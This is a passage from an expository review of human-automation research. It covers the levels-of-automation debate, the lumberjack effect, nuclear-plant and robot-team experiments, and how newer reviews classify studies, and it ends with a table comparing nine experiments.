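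Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off with nuclear power plant operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, using a computerized procedure system with four degrees of automation, including a manual version. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning date the original experiment to 2002 and describe their own work as a reanalysis.

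More automation did not reliably change the operators' workload or how well they dealt with equipment failures. Their situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, but this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems, meaning difficulty following and taking over work that the automation was doing. This result was statistically clearer and fits the lumberjack effect.

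In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the procedure system never failed in the experiment. Instead, a valve did not close, and a working procedure system may well make a stuck valve easier to handle. The storeroom equivalent would be testing how well a robot helps with a jammed door when the question is what the technician does after the robot breaks down.

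They also object to the awareness questionnaire, which asked operators which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is the kind of thing SAGAT tests. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed real differences in performance. Wickens and colleagues would also have given more weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty.

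Finally, they object that the experiment did not compare routine performance with performance after a failure, quoting a statement in the 2019 paper that it included no measure of routine performance. A year earlier, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance. *The Harder They Fall* (2020) answers the objections and keeps their conclusion that designers lack evidence for the trade-off in complex work. The stuck valve is a good reason not to count the experiment against the lumberjack effect, but the objections don't provide the missing evidence that professionals perform worse after more advanced automation fails.

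Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed a smaller experiment from 2002, in which automated procedures made routine work significantly more efficient. The experiment found no effect on workload, awareness or performance after failures, but it had at most 13 participants, judging by its test statistic. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

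Results from other experiments in realistic settings are mixed. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots made more tracking errors without automation than with it. But they responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything. This fits the idea that making the decision keeps people alert.

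In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Woods and Sarter's account of airline cockpits would suggest the opposite, since crews there had more work to do with the automation as problems grew. In Balfe and colleagues' study, performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, but they think a middle level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

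Results from inexperienced participants may transfer better than Jamieson and Skraaning fear, at least for some tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. It then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator and reports that the results supported the earlier findings.

### Too little data or the wrong concept?

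Jamieson and Skraaning's argument about students was part of a wider exchange in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about whether research methods were keeping up with automated vehicles and similar systems. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, who ran the 1999 automation-failure experiment with Endsley.

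Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have produced inconsistent results and that researchers should study more realistic work. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wants to keep the levels because they are convenient and nobody has a better replacement, and hopes that more detailed models will predict performance more accurately. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have been collecting data for 65 years and that a model that predicts poorly is not convenient. They suspect that the concept of levels of automation is itself at fault.

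Jamieson and Skraaning's best evidence for this comes from trying to measure the level of automation in realistic work. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six simulated plant scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long each automatic device was active, and how often operators stepped in. The results varied so much with the formula they used that almost any classification was possible, and none of the results matched the experts' classification. Researchers can't test whether more automation increases workload if they can't tell which of two scenarios is more automated.

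The problem is smaller in an experiment like Blocks World, where the researchers wrote the rules and each treatment clearly gave the agent more to do. It returns when someone applies the results to a real job, where a robot may choose its own route but need permission to open doors and have to stop whenever a person comes near.

People who use automation disagree about whether it is useful to divide it into levels. SAE, which sets standards for the car industry, adopted a scale for automated driving, but the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, both of which affect how the car moves. Several airlines introduced fixed levels for their cockpits and later dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked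 whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than this anecdote, because they had tried the levels in daily work.

### Levels or interdependence?

Johnson and colleagues argued as early as 2011 that researchers relied too heavily on levels of autonomy. They wrote that even methods that adjust autonomy during a task use the level both to judge the machine and to decide who should do what. They proposed starting with what the teammates need from each other. A level scale shows that the robot now chooses the room, but an analysis of interdependence also shows that the technician may need to know which room it chose, and that the robot may need to know which rooms the technician has found empty.

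The experiments in robot teams suggest that a designer needs to know both how autonomous a robot is and what information people have about its work. People could follow the explaining RescueBot better than the silent one, although the two were equally autonomous. In the Lego awareness test, people made more errors about current actions when the robot assigned every task than when they helped assign them, a difference that their access to the schedule would not have predicted.

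Endsley defended levels of automation in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, published in the same special issue as Kaber's article. This position reflects a concern that Endsley calls the *automation conundrum* in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* combines decades of research on this problem into a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, including ways to make them easier to oversee.

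Endsley rates each function of a system separately instead of giving the whole system one number. The slides set out a grid with levels from manual to fully autonomous along one side and functions, such as recognizing objects or guiding a vehicle, along the other. A designer can give a parts robot full autonomy in steering but only an advisory role in choosing parts. This answers much of the airlines' complaint. Jamieson and Skraaning object that with enough separate scales, researchers end up describing each system individually and can no longer make general predictions. They also point to questions that levels don't answer, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate agents or one that represents them all, and whether one person or the whole crew should talk to it.

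Researchers now disagree less about transparency. In 2021 slides for NASA, Wickens still argues that failures cause greater problems at higher degrees of automation, but he adds that transparency can reduce these problems by supporting situation awareness. The 2014 analysis had found no sign that differences in displays explained the results, although Onnasch and colleagues warned that it had little statistical power to detect such an effect.

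### What the newer reviews count

Recent reviews cover many more studies, but mostly classify them by topic. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104 studies of human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025 by their main subject. Performance was the largest group, with 24 studies, while trust had 15 and autonomy only eight. These counts measure how often researchers studied each subject, not whether autonomy helped.

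The categories also make the trade-off harder to see, because Kargarnovin and colleagues count reduced workload as a sign of good performance. A team that worked no faster but felt less busy could therefore count as a success. They did not rate the quality of individual studies, because the methods varied too much for a single scoring system. They also searched for terms such as "human-AI teaming", which experiments on robot supervision don't always use.

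Some of the studies they describe do relate to opacity. Siu and colleagues found that players preferred the partner that was easier to coordinate with, although teams did not perform meaningfully better with either partner, much as in Blocks World. Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make a team perform worse even though it made the AI system more accurate, because the system no longer behaved as its users had learned to expect. People can therefore find an agent harder to predict even when its autonomy stays the same.

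Wang and colleagues reviewed 133 studies and sorted them by stages in a team's life. Most were about assigning roles or working together, and few were about how teams form or improve over the long term. The researchers grouped errors, accuracy and similar measures under "effectiveness". They also list the Blocks World paper among earlier reviews, summarizing it as a work on autonomy and team performance and leaving out its results on burden and opacity.

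A 2022 review of human-autonomy teams by O'Neill and colleagues organizes research by inputs, outputs and the processes that connect them. For example, a robot's autonomy is an input, communication is a process and completion time is an output. Wang and colleagues object that this kind of framework treats a team as fixed, when its roles and goals may change as it works.

### Nine robot-team experiments side by side

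The table compares the main robot-team experiments. The last three columns show what happened when an experiment gave the agent more decisions to make.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Work or workload | Knowledge of the agent | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2008 | 12 | Help with scheduling and firing for four drones | Time per problem fell | No direct test; many problems went unnoticed | Missed problems reduced estimated fan-out least at the highest automation |
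| Johnson and colleagues, 2012 | 24 | Agent took over actions, then rooms, then blocks | Rankings and command counts fell | Rankings fell | No reliable difference in time; most errors at full autonomy |
| Gombolay and colleagues, 2015 | 24 | Robot assigned the team's tasks | Planning time fell | Not tested | Team finished faster |
| Gombolay and colleagues, 2017 | 20 | Robot assigned the team's tasks | Not tested with awareness | SAGAT errors highest when robot decided everything | Not tested with awareness |
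| Rebensky and colleagues, 2022 | 41 | Drones classified targets | NASA-TLX fell in one step | Not tested | Accuracy rose, then levelled off |
| Verhagen and colleagues, 2022 | 72 | Robot's messages, not its autonomy | No reliable difference on NASA-TLX | SAGAT scores highest with reasons | No reliable effect of messages |
| Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023 | 20 | Robot chose the order of work | Ratings rose with a fast robot | Not tested | Slightly slower per tile |
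| Salikutluk and colleagues, 2024 | 50 | Robot waited, asked, suggested or acted | Commands fell overall | Not tested | No reliable difference in score |
| Spenceley and Mehta, 2026 | 21 or 22 teams | Robot replaced a human navigator | No reliable difference on one question | Not tested | No reliable difference in victims found |

Only Blocks World measured workload, opacity and performance while varying the agent's autonomy. Verhagen and colleagues measured all three but kept autonomy constant. To assess the trade-offs using the other studies, a reader has to combine workload results from one experiment with awareness results from another, even though the people, tasks and robots were different.

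Applying Onnasch and colleagues' method to these experiments shows how much a pooled number can depend on small choices. Completion times in Blocks World did not differ significantly, so all four treatments tie and τ is 0. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, people identified targets significantly better in the two more automated conditions than in the two less automated ones, which gives a τ of 0.82. The published tests of assembly times in the 2015 Lego experiment also give 0.82. The average of the three is 0.54, close to the 0.51 that Onnasch and colleagues found for routine performance.

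But the three Lego arrangements would tie on assembly time under two-sided tests and the stricter threshold that Gombolay and colleagues used in 2017. The Lego experiment's τ would then drop to 0 and the average τ to 0.27, with no change in the assembly times.

The average also combines different decisions: labelling targets in the drone experiment, choosing where to go and what to fetch in Blocks World, and assigning everyone's tasks in the Lego experiment. A designer can't use it to choose which decision to hand over next.

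Even within one experiment, ranking conditions by their level of automation can hide the effect of automating a particular decision. Onnasch and colleagues recorded workload as rising with automation in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment (τ = 0.80). But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber report lower workload when the computer selected the option. Both findings can be true because the ranking covers every way the experiment divided the work, not just who selected the option.

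The workload measures don't match either. The Blocks World rankings don't show how large the differences were, and NASA-TLX scores depend on the whole task. Average scores were 30 to 45 in the rescue game and 53 to 61 in the drone experiment. But the drone operators also had to choose a convoy route, so RescueBot was not necessarily easier to manage than a drone.

Dividing each difference by its standard deviation would put the questionnaires on a common scale, but they would still measure different things. Pooling awareness rankings with SAGAT scores would also hide any mismatch between confidence and accuracy, such as the possible one in the 2017 Lego experiment.

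Even SAGAT scores are hard to compare, because the rescue game and the Lego task used different questions and scoring rules. To compare awareness across robots, researchers would at least need to ask similar questions about location, reasons and next actions, and report the answers for each topic separately.

Command counts are the hardest to combine with anything else because a game's rules can set them in advance, as they did for the most autonomous agent in Blocks World.
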